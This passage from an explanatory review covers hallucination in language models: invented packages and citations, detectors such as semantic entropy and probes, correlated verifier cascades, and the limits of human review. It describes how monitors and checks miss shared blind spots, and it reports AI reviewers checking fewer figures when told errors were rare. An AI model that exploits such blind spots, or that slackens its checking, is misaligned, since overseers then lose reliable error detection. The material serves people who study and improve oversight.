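| Self-refinement | 18.7% | 17.1% | 17.8% |

Neither method removed more than about one in seven invented names. Part of the reason may be that many errors did not come from missing facts. About 45% of the supposed crates were real parts of the standard library that the model had referred to incorrectly, and many others were slight misspellings of real crates. Timing may also matter, because retrieval has to predict which crates the code will need, while self-refinement can examine the names the model used. The poor result for retrieval may not apply to a system that searches a larger collection or looks up each name after the model writes it.

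The rate is also high partly because the study counts misplaced standard-library names as errors. Without them, it would be about 12%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated an earlier study of Python and JavaScript packages and found that five newer models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave. The best of these models did about as well as the best one from 2024.

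Looking up every name in the official registry would catch most invented packages, but a package that passes the lookup could still be unsafe. Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can register a name that models often invent and fill the package with malicious code.

### Errors in systems connected to search

Access to web search doesn't stop models from inventing sources either. *GhostCite* (2026) tested citations from 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. Turning on online search had no consistent effect. The paper attributes this to gaps in what the models know about publications, but search should be able to fill such gaps. The models may often have written citations from memory even when they could have looked them up.

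*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) measured how often systems cite invented web addresses. Eight models with search invented 4.8% of the addresses they cited. Two deep research agents, which run many searches and combine the results into a report, invented 10.7%. Links that didn't work, including links to pages that had since moved or disappeared, made up 6.8% and 16.2% respectively.

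The two agents differed greatly, so the extra searching may not be the cause. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited about 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per question. OpenAI's cited about 41 and invented 3.5%, or between one and two per question. The paper suggests that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but could not confirm this. Such a rule would prevent invented addresses, but the agent could still cite a real page that doesn't support its claim.

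## What a detector can and cannot catch

A detector can check whether a cited page supports a claim, which a rule against citing unvisited pages can't do. Most detectors return a score for how likely an answer is to be wrong, based on one or more of four main kinds of information: other answers from the same model, the model's internal activations, outside sources, and another model's verdict.

### Disagreement among samples

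When a model has no firm answer to a question, its answer often changes from one sample to the next. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes give the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure this variation in three steps:

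1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. "Pereira" and "It's Pereira" therefore count as one answer.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

In the simpler version of the method, p is each group's share of the samples, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

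Suppose seven samples name Halvorsen as head of the port authority, two name Pereira and one names somebody else. The semantic entropy is then

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. The system flags the answer if the entropy is above a chosen threshold. The entropy would still be 0.80 if seven samples had named Pereira, so it can indicate that the answer is unreliable but not which name is right.

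Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691. The method needs no labelled examples, but it requires generating ten extra answers to every question and comparing them. Its simpler version needs no access to the model's internals.

Semantic entropy should miss any error that the model repeats in every sample. A common misconception in the training text can cause such an error, and so can an old press release that leads the model to answer "Halvorsen" every time. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) attributes other consistent, confident errors to misleading statistical associations in the training text, and reports that confidence measures and probes also miss them. The grouping step can cause false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked when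 a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and some samples gave only the year while others gave the full date. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### Probes on activations

As a model processes a token, each network layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A simple probe takes the list h from one network layer and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

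where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers fit the weights w and the constant b to answers that they have labelled right or wrong. The probe then adds almost no cost, because the model computes the activations anyway. But it requires access to the model's internals, and developers have to choose where to attach it. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, found that the best position was always at an intermediate network layer but varied considerably between models and datasets.

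A probe can catch an error that appears in every sample, provided the activations differ from those that produce a true answer. It should do badly when the model processes the error just as it would a true answer, which may happen if thousands of web pages still name Halvorsen as director. A probe may also miss kinds of error that its training examples didn't include.

### Outside evidence and other models

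A third kind of detector splits an answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one and checks whether the evidence supports it. This can catch an error that the model repeats confidently, because the evidence comes from outside the model. But it is slow, because a single sentence can contain many claims, and each may need several searches and model calls.

These detectors will probably miss a false claim if the source they check contains the same error. If the system checks "Halvorsen" only against the press release the answer came from, it won't catch the error. Detectors of this kind also can't determine whether a claim is true when they find no evidence about it. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, name coverage and retrieval speed as the main constraints on this approach.

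The fourth kind is a second model that reads the question and answer and judges whether the answer is right. It is easy to set up because it needs only text and an instruction. Without sources, it depends on what it learned in training, so it will probably miss errors about facts that neither model learned and misconceptions that both learned. It may also reject a true answer if it didn't learn the fact involved.

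Giving the judge the source text helps only if it reads the text well. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors, including a judge model, on answers based on supplied documents. The detectors did considerably worse on errors that had occurred naturally in retrieval systems. On one dataset, the F1 scores of all five fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the context exceeded 5,000 characters, which is only a few pages. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct.

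### A detector that sees only true statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether detection is possible in principle, even with unlimited time and computing power. They describe a game between a detector and an adversary:

1. The detector knows a numbered list of possible worlds. Each world is a set of statements, the ones that are true in it. (The paper calls these sets languages.)
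2. The adversary secretly picks one world, K, as the real one. It also picks G, the set of statements that the model can produce.
3. The adversary reveals the statements in K one at a time, in any order. It may repeat statements, but each one must appear eventually.
4. After each statement, the detector decides whether the model hallucinates, meaning that G contains something outside K. It can check whether any particular statement belongs to G or to any world on the list.

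The detector succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its verdicts are correct.

A small example shows how a detector can fail. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only statements 1 through n are true, and in one further world every statement is true. The model produces every statement. The adversary starts by revealing statement 1 over and over. The real world may be world 1, in which case the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually report a hallucination. Once it does, the adversary repeats statement 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, then moves on to statement 3, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary reveals every statement, so every statement is true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector reported a hallucination infinitely many times.

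Detection is difficult because a true statement can rule out worlds in which it is false, but not a world in which more is true. Language identification has the same difficulty. There, an algorithm receives the same sequence and must identify the set it comes from. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when a successful identification algorithm does.

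The proof first shows that an algorithm that identifies K can detect hallucinations by comparing the model's statements with K one by one. It then shows that a detector can identify K if we treat each world on the list as though it were a model's output. The revealed statements eventually rule out every world that lacks a true statement, and the detector rules out every world that contains a false one, so the first world left on the list is eventually K.

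Identification is impossible for many lists, but it is possible for the one the paper uses as an illustration. Each set in that list contains the multiples of some number, such as all the even numbers. The smallest number in each set identifies it and must eventually appear, so a detector can succeed with these sets, although Karbasi and colleagues say none can. The theorem doesn't depend on this illustration.

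Labelled false statements make detection possible for every list of worlds. Suppose the adversary must label every possible statement true or false. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model can produce. If the model can produce any falsehood, the detector will eventually reach its label. In the example, if only statements 1 and 2 are true, the detector reports a hallucination when it sees the label on statement 3.

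Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training with expert feedback, but it is weak evidence about working detectors. The formal detector has to decide whether a model ever produces a falsehood, and we already know that current models do. A working detector has to identify which answers are false, and it can be useful even if it catches only some of them. Semantic entropy catches some without any labels, which is consistent with the theorem. The detector in the positive result recognises only falsehoods that somebody has already labelled, whereas a probe has to judge statements nobody has labelled. The paper leaves open how many labels a detector needs and whether it can tolerate mistakes in them.

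The theorem shows why a complete list of truths is useful. Although an official registry of software packages contains only real names, a detector that knows the registry is complete can treat every other name as false. In the game, by contrast, the detector never learns whether the adversary has more true statements to reveal.

### Flagging invented names in long answers

Labelling false statements in long answers is expensive because a single sentence often mixes true and false details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, automated the labelling for entities such as names, dates and citations. They had models write long answers to questions on subjects including medicine, law and history. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking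 enough information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

These labels contain many mistakes. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into text based on Wikipedia, and the labelling system found 729 of them, or 81%. It also wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

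Obeso and colleagues used the labels to train probes that score every token as the model writes it. Each entity gets the highest score among its tokens, since the error in a phrase like "born in 2002" may lie only in the last digits. They also trained a stronger probe together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The adapters can change what the model writes, though a penalty during training can keep the changes small.

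The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of errors caught when the detector wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
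| Mathematics | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The probes were not trained on the medical or mathematics tests, so their scores there are evidence of transfer. The mathematics result is more surprising because those solutions contain no entities to check and the label depends only on the final answer. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, semantic entropy scored 0.85 in mathematics, about the same as the simple probe.

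The comparison on long answers gives the probes an advantage over semantic entropy. The same labelling system produced the training and test labels, so a probe can score higher by learning that system's patterns, including its mistakes, which semantic entropy cannot do. The trivia test is also easier than ordinary use, because it includes only questions that the model answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times.

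A probe trained on one model could also detect errors in text written by another, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. It must therefore rely largely on signals that the models share rather than on the particular state of the model that wrote the text. The errors it misses should mainly be false relations between real things, such as a claim that Pereira succeeded the wrong person, where both names are real. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the method does not reliably cover them.

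### How far to trust the reported scores

Some detectors score well because the test itself reveals the answer. *PARALLAX* compared 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which include the answer text in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the wording of right and wrong answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. In the other two datasets, models wrote their answers freely. On RAGTruth, where human experts labelled answers based on supplied material, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance. However, two trained probes reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, which has automatic labels. One of these probes was the paper's own, and the other dates from 2023.

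RAGTruth can also make a detector look better than it is. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that it mixes three tasks with very different error rates. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into text, compared with 52% in question answering and 46% in summarisation. A rule that flags all the data-to-text answers and no others scores 0.71. ReDeEP, then the leading detector on this dataset, scores 0.73 overall but only 0.40 to 0.64 within the individual tasks.

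Simple probes scored 0.64 to 0.69 within the tasks, so the activations seem to contain some useful information. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, the scores fell to about 0.5. This seems to conflict with the successful transfer that Obeso and colleagues report. Obeso's probes may have transferred better because they learned from about 25,000 varied samples, and because the medical test used the same kind of long answer and labelling system. RAGTruth also concerns answers that depart from a supplied text, an error Obeso's probes don't target. An engineer should therefore test a probe on the system's own questions and errors before relying on it.

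Poor labels can inflate scores as well. Many studies mark an answer wrong if it shares too few words with a reference answer. Long correct answers often fail this test, which makes a detector that responds mainly to length look accurate. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced these labels with a judge model's verdicts, which agreed much better with human annotators. For Mistral-7B on one question set, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for a detector based on token probabilities and from 0.84 to 0.73 for semantic entropy. Some scores for Llama-3.1-8B rose.

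With the new labels, and with example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers scored 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy scored 0.77 and 0.73, so grouping the samples by meaning worked only slightly better than measuring their length. The length of a single answer scored 0.67 and 0.69. But the study counted refusals as hallucinations, so its scores partly reflect how well each method detects refusals.

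### What to do with a flagged answer

A flag doesn't remove an error. The system still has to abstain, generate another answer, correct the suspect claim or ask a person.

Suppose the assistant that gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong has a new detector, which flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. These rates are close to those of Obeso and colleagues' best probe on long answers, although theirs apply to single entities, not whole answers. The detector flags 140 wrong answers and 80 right ones. If the system abstains on all 220, it gives 780 answers, of which 60 are wrong. The error rate among answered questions falls from 20% to 7.7%, and users lose 80 correct answers.

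A higher threshold flags fewer answers of both kinds. The same detector's rates at the other two thresholds in this table are invented. The last three columns give the number of right answers minus a penalty for each wrong one.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Right answers lost | Errors left | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | 200 | 600 | 200 | −1,000 |
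| High | 80 | 16 | 120 | 664 | 424 | −296 |
| Middle | 140 | 80 | 60 | 660 | 540 | 180 |
| Low | 180 | 320 | 20 | 460 | 420 | 300 |

Each threshold is best at one of the three penalties. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 40 more errors but loses 240 more right answers, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than six times as much harm as a right answer does good. An AUROC can't show which threshold to use, because it averages over all thresholds and doesn't account for how much harm an error does.

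Making a model abstain when a detector flags its answer can also lose many correct answers. Obeso and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and had it stop and abstain whenever a probe score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Reducing its errors substantially meant losing about half of its correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical for ordinary use.

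Generating another answer can recover some of the questions lost to abstention. If every question were equally hard, regenerating the 220 answers flagged at the middle threshold until each one passed would give about 203 right answers and 17 wrong ones. The real result would probably be worse because, as with the programming tasks, questions that need another attempt are usually harder than average.

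Correction works best when the detector shows which detail is suspect, as an entity-level probe does, because the system can then look up that name or date. Correction requires extra searches. It can also introduce errors, because 80 of the 220 flagged answers were already correct and a bad source could lead the system to change some of them.

A person who spends three minutes on each flagged answer would need 11 hours to check all 220. If that person made no mistakes, the assistant would give 940 right answers and the 60 wrong ones that the detector did not flag.

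## Why several checks in a row add less than expected

The errors that one detector misses are often the hardest to catch, so a second detector may miss a larger share of them than it does of errors in general. At its middle threshold, the detector in the last example missed 60 of the 200 wrong answers. If a second and a third detector each missed 30% of the errors left by the one before, 18 would remain after the second and about five after the third. Detectors that miss 30% of errors in general will often leave more than that.

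### The independence rule

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) generalizes the engineer's calculation. As with resampling, a check that accepts right answers at rate b and wrong answers at rate a multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by b/a. Passing k independent checks with these rates multiplies the odds by (b/a)ᵏ.

Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and a check accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. Five independent checks of this kind multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by (1/0.3)⁵, or about 412. The odds rise from even to about 412 to 1, so 99.8% of the answers that pass all five checks are right.

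Independence here means that passing one check doesn't make a wrong answer any more likely to pass another, and that the same is true of right answers. Two checks can come from different companies and still not be independent.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several programmers write separate programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority output. The case for the method relied on the programs failing independently.

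Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed.

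Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million tests, ten times the roughly 126 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. Many of the shared failures involved programs from both universities. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one had overlooked that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

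The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the gain from extra versions may be smaller than it would be if versions failed independently, not that extra versions are useless. A later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence of some gain but no agreement on its size.

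Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why such failures coincide. Some inputs are harder than others. Write θ(x) for the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. On any one input, two separately written programs may fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

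P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance term is the extra risk, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs and all inputs are equally hard, both fail on 1 input in 10,000. If the failures all occur on a hard 2% of inputs, where each program fails half the time, both fail on 1 in 200.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written using different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. In that case, two programs can fail together less often than independence predicts. Using different methods therefore helps only to the extent that different inputs are hard for each method.

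### Errors that survive a check

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies similar reasoning to checks on a language model's answers. In Han's probability model, each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check. Some errors are obvious and rarely pass, while others nearly always do.

If 250 of 500 wrong answers each have a 10% chance of passing any given check and the other 250 have a 50% chance, the first check lets through 25 + 125 = 150, or 30%. Of those 150, 125 are the harder kind to catch, so a second check lets through about 65, or 43%. If the checks were independent, the second would let through only 30% of the 150, or 45.

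In general, a wrong answer passes k checks with probability E[αᵏ], the average of αᵏ over all the system's wrong answers. If a share p of the answers was right to begin with, and the checks accept every right answer, the share that is right after k checks is

r = p / (p + (1 − p) × E[αᵏ])

If α is the same for every wrong answer, E[αᵏ] equals (E[α])ᵏ, which is the independence rule. If α varies, E[αᵏ] is larger than (E[α])ᵏ for every k above 1.

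Han measures how much α varies by the correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer:

ρ = Var(α) / (ā(1 − ā))

where ā is the average false-accept rate. In Han's main example, ā and ρ are both 0.3, and α follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. These choices give a simple rule for an error that has already passed j checks. It passes the next one with probability

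(0.7 + j) / (2.33 + j)

This figure is 30% at the first check, 51% at the second, 62% at the third and 74% at the fifth. The table follows 1,000 answers, 500 of which are right.

| Checks passed | Wrong answers left if independent | Wrong answers left if correlated | Share right if independent | Share right if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 77 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
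| 3 | 14 | 48 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 9 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

An engineer can't detect this difference by measuring one check, because both columns start at the same point. After five checks, there are 20 times as many errors as the independence rule predicts, and after ten, about 3,000 times as many. Further checks still help, but slowly. In this example, once there are many checks, doubling their number only cuts the remaining errors to about a third.

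An engineer can estimate the correlation ρ by collecting wrong answers from the system and running the check twice on each one. If 30% pass each run and 15.3% pass both, then ρ = (0.153 − 0.3²)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3. The errors have to come from the system itself, because a check may catch random or planted mistakes much more easily.

Han tested the method only on simulated data. An estimate from eight verdicts per answer put the share of correct answers after five checks at 95.4%, and the true figure was 95.3%. But the simulation followed the same assumptions as the theory, so the close match shows only that the estimation works when those assumptions hold. The correlation of 0.3 is illustrative and was not measured on any real check. The general conclusion is more secure because it assumes only that some errors are harder for the checks to catch than others.

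### The blind-spot ceiling

The share of right answers in the table eventually approaches 100%, because every error has some chance of failing a check. A blind spot changes this. If 10% of the errors always pass, 50 of the 500 wrong answers remain however many checks the system runs. The share that is right can't exceed

500 / (500 + 50) = 90.9%

For the assistant that starts with 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, the same blind spot leaves 20 errors, which caps accuracy at 97.6%. Adding more checks of the same kind does not raise this ceiling, whereas the ceiling on resampling depends on how good the check is.

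Adding a check with a different blind spot raises the ceiling. If each check misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%, or 5 of the 500 errors, and the ceiling rises to 99%. Han therefore recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of repeating a check. For example, adding a registry lookup to a judge model can catch an invented package name that every judge model accepts.

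Blind spots are hard to measure. Han simulated one system in which 10% of errors pass every check and another in which those errors pass each check 97% of the time. The ceilings are 91% and 100%, but the results look almost the same with five verdicts per error, and telling them apart took around 50. The distinction hardly matters for a system with five checks, because 86% of the errors that pass each check 97% of the time would get through all five.

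### When another check makes things worse

Real checks also reject some right answers, and each extra check can reject more of them. Han therefore lets the probability of passing vary among right answers as well as wrong ones. In the next example, this probability averages 67% for right answers, and few of them pass almost every time. Wrong answers behave as before, and an answer must pass every check.

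| Checks | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 231 | 77 | 75.1% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 28 | 9 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% |

The share of remaining answers that are right peaks after five checks. The sixth check passes 78% of the remaining errors but only 76% of the remaining right answers, so it lowers that share. Under the independence rule, the share would be over 99.9% after ten checks.

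An engineer should usually stop adding checks well before the peak, because checks also remove some right answers. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, one check gives the best result here, a net of 183 (333 right answers minus 150 errors), compared with 66 for five checks.

The resampling formula shows that the reliability of an accepted answer depends on how often right answers pass, even when the system can generate a new answer after each rejection. Han's suggestion that false rejections then only require extra attempts is therefore too optimistic.

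### Mistakes that different models share

Using a different model as the check helps only if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Helm had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and about 12,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

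When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities.

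Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would probably also agree more than a third of the time. If the answer key contains mistakes, models that agree on the right answer may even be counted as sharing an error. The results therefore don't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same text. But when one model checks another, a shared mistake does the same harm whatever caused it.

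Suppose a judge answers each question itself, accepts any answer that matches its own, and is wrong on half of the questions the first model got wrong. If the two models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers. If they agreed only as often as chance predicts, it would accept 17%. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested judges of this kind and found that the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

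A larger panel may not add much either. Han cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### A model reviewing its own work

The cheapest check is to ask the model that wrote the answer to review it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook mistakes because the mistakes are in their own text. He inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's unfinished reply, and counted how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The blind spot is the proportional loss of accuracy:

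blind spot = 1 − accuracy with the error in the reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message

If a model recovers from an error 60% of the time when it is in the user's message, but 21% of the time when the same error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models not trained to reason at length was 64.5%. The models could evidently recognise many of these errors but often didn't correct them in their own replies.

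Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Models trained to reason step by step had almost no blind spot, which Tsui attributes partly to the many corrections in their training data.

Han cites the 64.5% as the share of a model's own errors that survive self-checking, but Tsui had planted those errors. Tsui also tested errors that models had really made and left uncorrected. When he moved each one to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. It also suggests that changing who appears to have made an error would fix relatively few real errors.

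*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a related remedy, in which the model reviews its work in a fresh session without the earlier conversation. Song used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

| Review | Share of errors found | Share of findings correct | F1 |
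|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, a second time | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that he couldn't verify the records of one same-session run, because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Without that run, the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review is no longer statistically significant. The fresh session still beats a second same-session review, although the reviews in those two conditions also differed in language.

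Song's results therefore give a reason not to repeat a review in the same conversation, but they don't show that a fresh session is better than reviewing once. Every condition missed more than 70% of the errors. The errors were also planted, so the results can't show whether a fresh session helps with the mistakes the model itself tends to make, which are the most likely to fall in a shared blind spot.

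### People as the final check

People might make better final checks than another model because people and models make different kinds of mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) compare doctors with models in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. Fatigue and recently seen cases can mislead a doctor, while a model may invent a reference or change its answer when the same facts come in a different order. The paper cites a study of 2,133 written cases in which models' errors differed more from doctors' errors than from each other. But it also cites evidence from mammography that the lesions radiologists find hard are hard for AI systems too.

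Amoei and colleagues measured no overlap themselves, but they propose an audit that a hospital could run. The doctor records a diagnosis without seeing the model's answer, the model works from the same information, and reviewers mark both. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. Overall, then, doctors err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. Independent errors would coincide in

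9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%

of cases, so the observed overlap is about twice that. They suggest rejecting a tool if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the independent rate. This is a demanding test. Even a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because so few shared errors occur that the estimate is imprecise. With 20,000 cases it would pass 60%.

An audit of separate judgements also can't show what happens once the doctor sees the model's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which incorrect model recommendations lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctor's answer can also influence the model's. In a sample of 58 cases from another trial, the model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first.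 Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors record their own view before seeing the model's. By the same logic, the model should answer without access to the doctor's view.

Other experiments found similar deference outside medicine. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted a model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The model had low confidence on these questions, so human judgement should have been most useful there.

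Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people several kinds of help with checking facts. The kinds that helped most when the model was right did the most harm when it was wrong, so they produced no overall gain. Another kind raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right, with no significant change where it was wrong. How a system presents its help may therefore matter as much as whether a person is involved.

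Errors are also harder for people to catch when a more accurate model makes fewer of them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common. In one study, where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Pooling several people's judgements didn't help in that condition because most judgements of the targets were wrong, just as a vote among samples fails when most of the samples are wrong.

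Improving the model can still reduce the number of errors that get through, even if the reviewer then misses a larger share of them. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and a reviewer misses 30% of those errors, so 60 get through. If a better model gets only 20 wrong but the reviewer misses 60% of them, 12 get through. If the reviewer still missed only 30%, 6 would get through.

Reviewers may also have good reason to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who searches a draft for a possible mistake. On average it takes five minutes to find a mistake that is there, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with it later if it gets through. At each point, another minute of checking has a one-in-five chance of finding any mistake that remains, and finding it saves 590 minutes. The extra minute is worthwhile only while the chance that a mistake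 remains is above

5 / 590 = 0.85%

The person should therefore stop checking when the remaining error rate reaches 0.85%, whether the model's drafts were wrong 10% of the time or 1%. The better model cuts the checking time from about 12 minutes to less than one, but the same share of mistakes gets through, so the better model and the human check are strongly substitutive. The final error rate falls only once the model's own error rate is below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worth the time. The remaining error rate would vary somewhat if people search differently from how Lijo assumes.

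Human reviewers may also stop paying attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, also theoretical, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. The human experiments above support this concern only indirectly, because they varied how common the targets were or compared right and wrong suggestions, and didn't follow reviewers as a model improved.

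Lijo did vary what reviewers believed about the error rate, but his reviewers were AI systems. They checked drafts containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times lower than the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts instead of none. People may react less sharply, since this reviewer tended to check either everything or almost nothing.

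To stop checking safely, a reviewer needs good evidence of the model's error rate on that kind of work. In Lijo's example, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85% takes 352 fully audited drafts with no mistakes.

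## Which pairs of layers reinforce each other and which overlap

Checks of the same kind overlap because they tend to miss the same difficult errors. Layers in different parts of a system are more likely to catch different errors, but few studies report all four error rates needed to test this. The most complete data are on training combined with either retrieval or the generation procedure.

### Training and retrieval in one scaling law

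A developer with a large collection of text can train a model on it or leave it in a searchable store. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how these two uses interact. The researchers trained models of six sizes from scratch, ranging from 30 million to 3 billion parameters (numerical weights), on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They tested each model at intervals during training on nine sets of questions, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the system fetched five passages per question from a store of up to 20 billion tokens, which came from the same body of web text but had not been used in training.

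Their main measure is the perplexity of the right answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. Without retrieval, perplexity follows a familiar kind of scaling law:

P(N, D) = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + L₀

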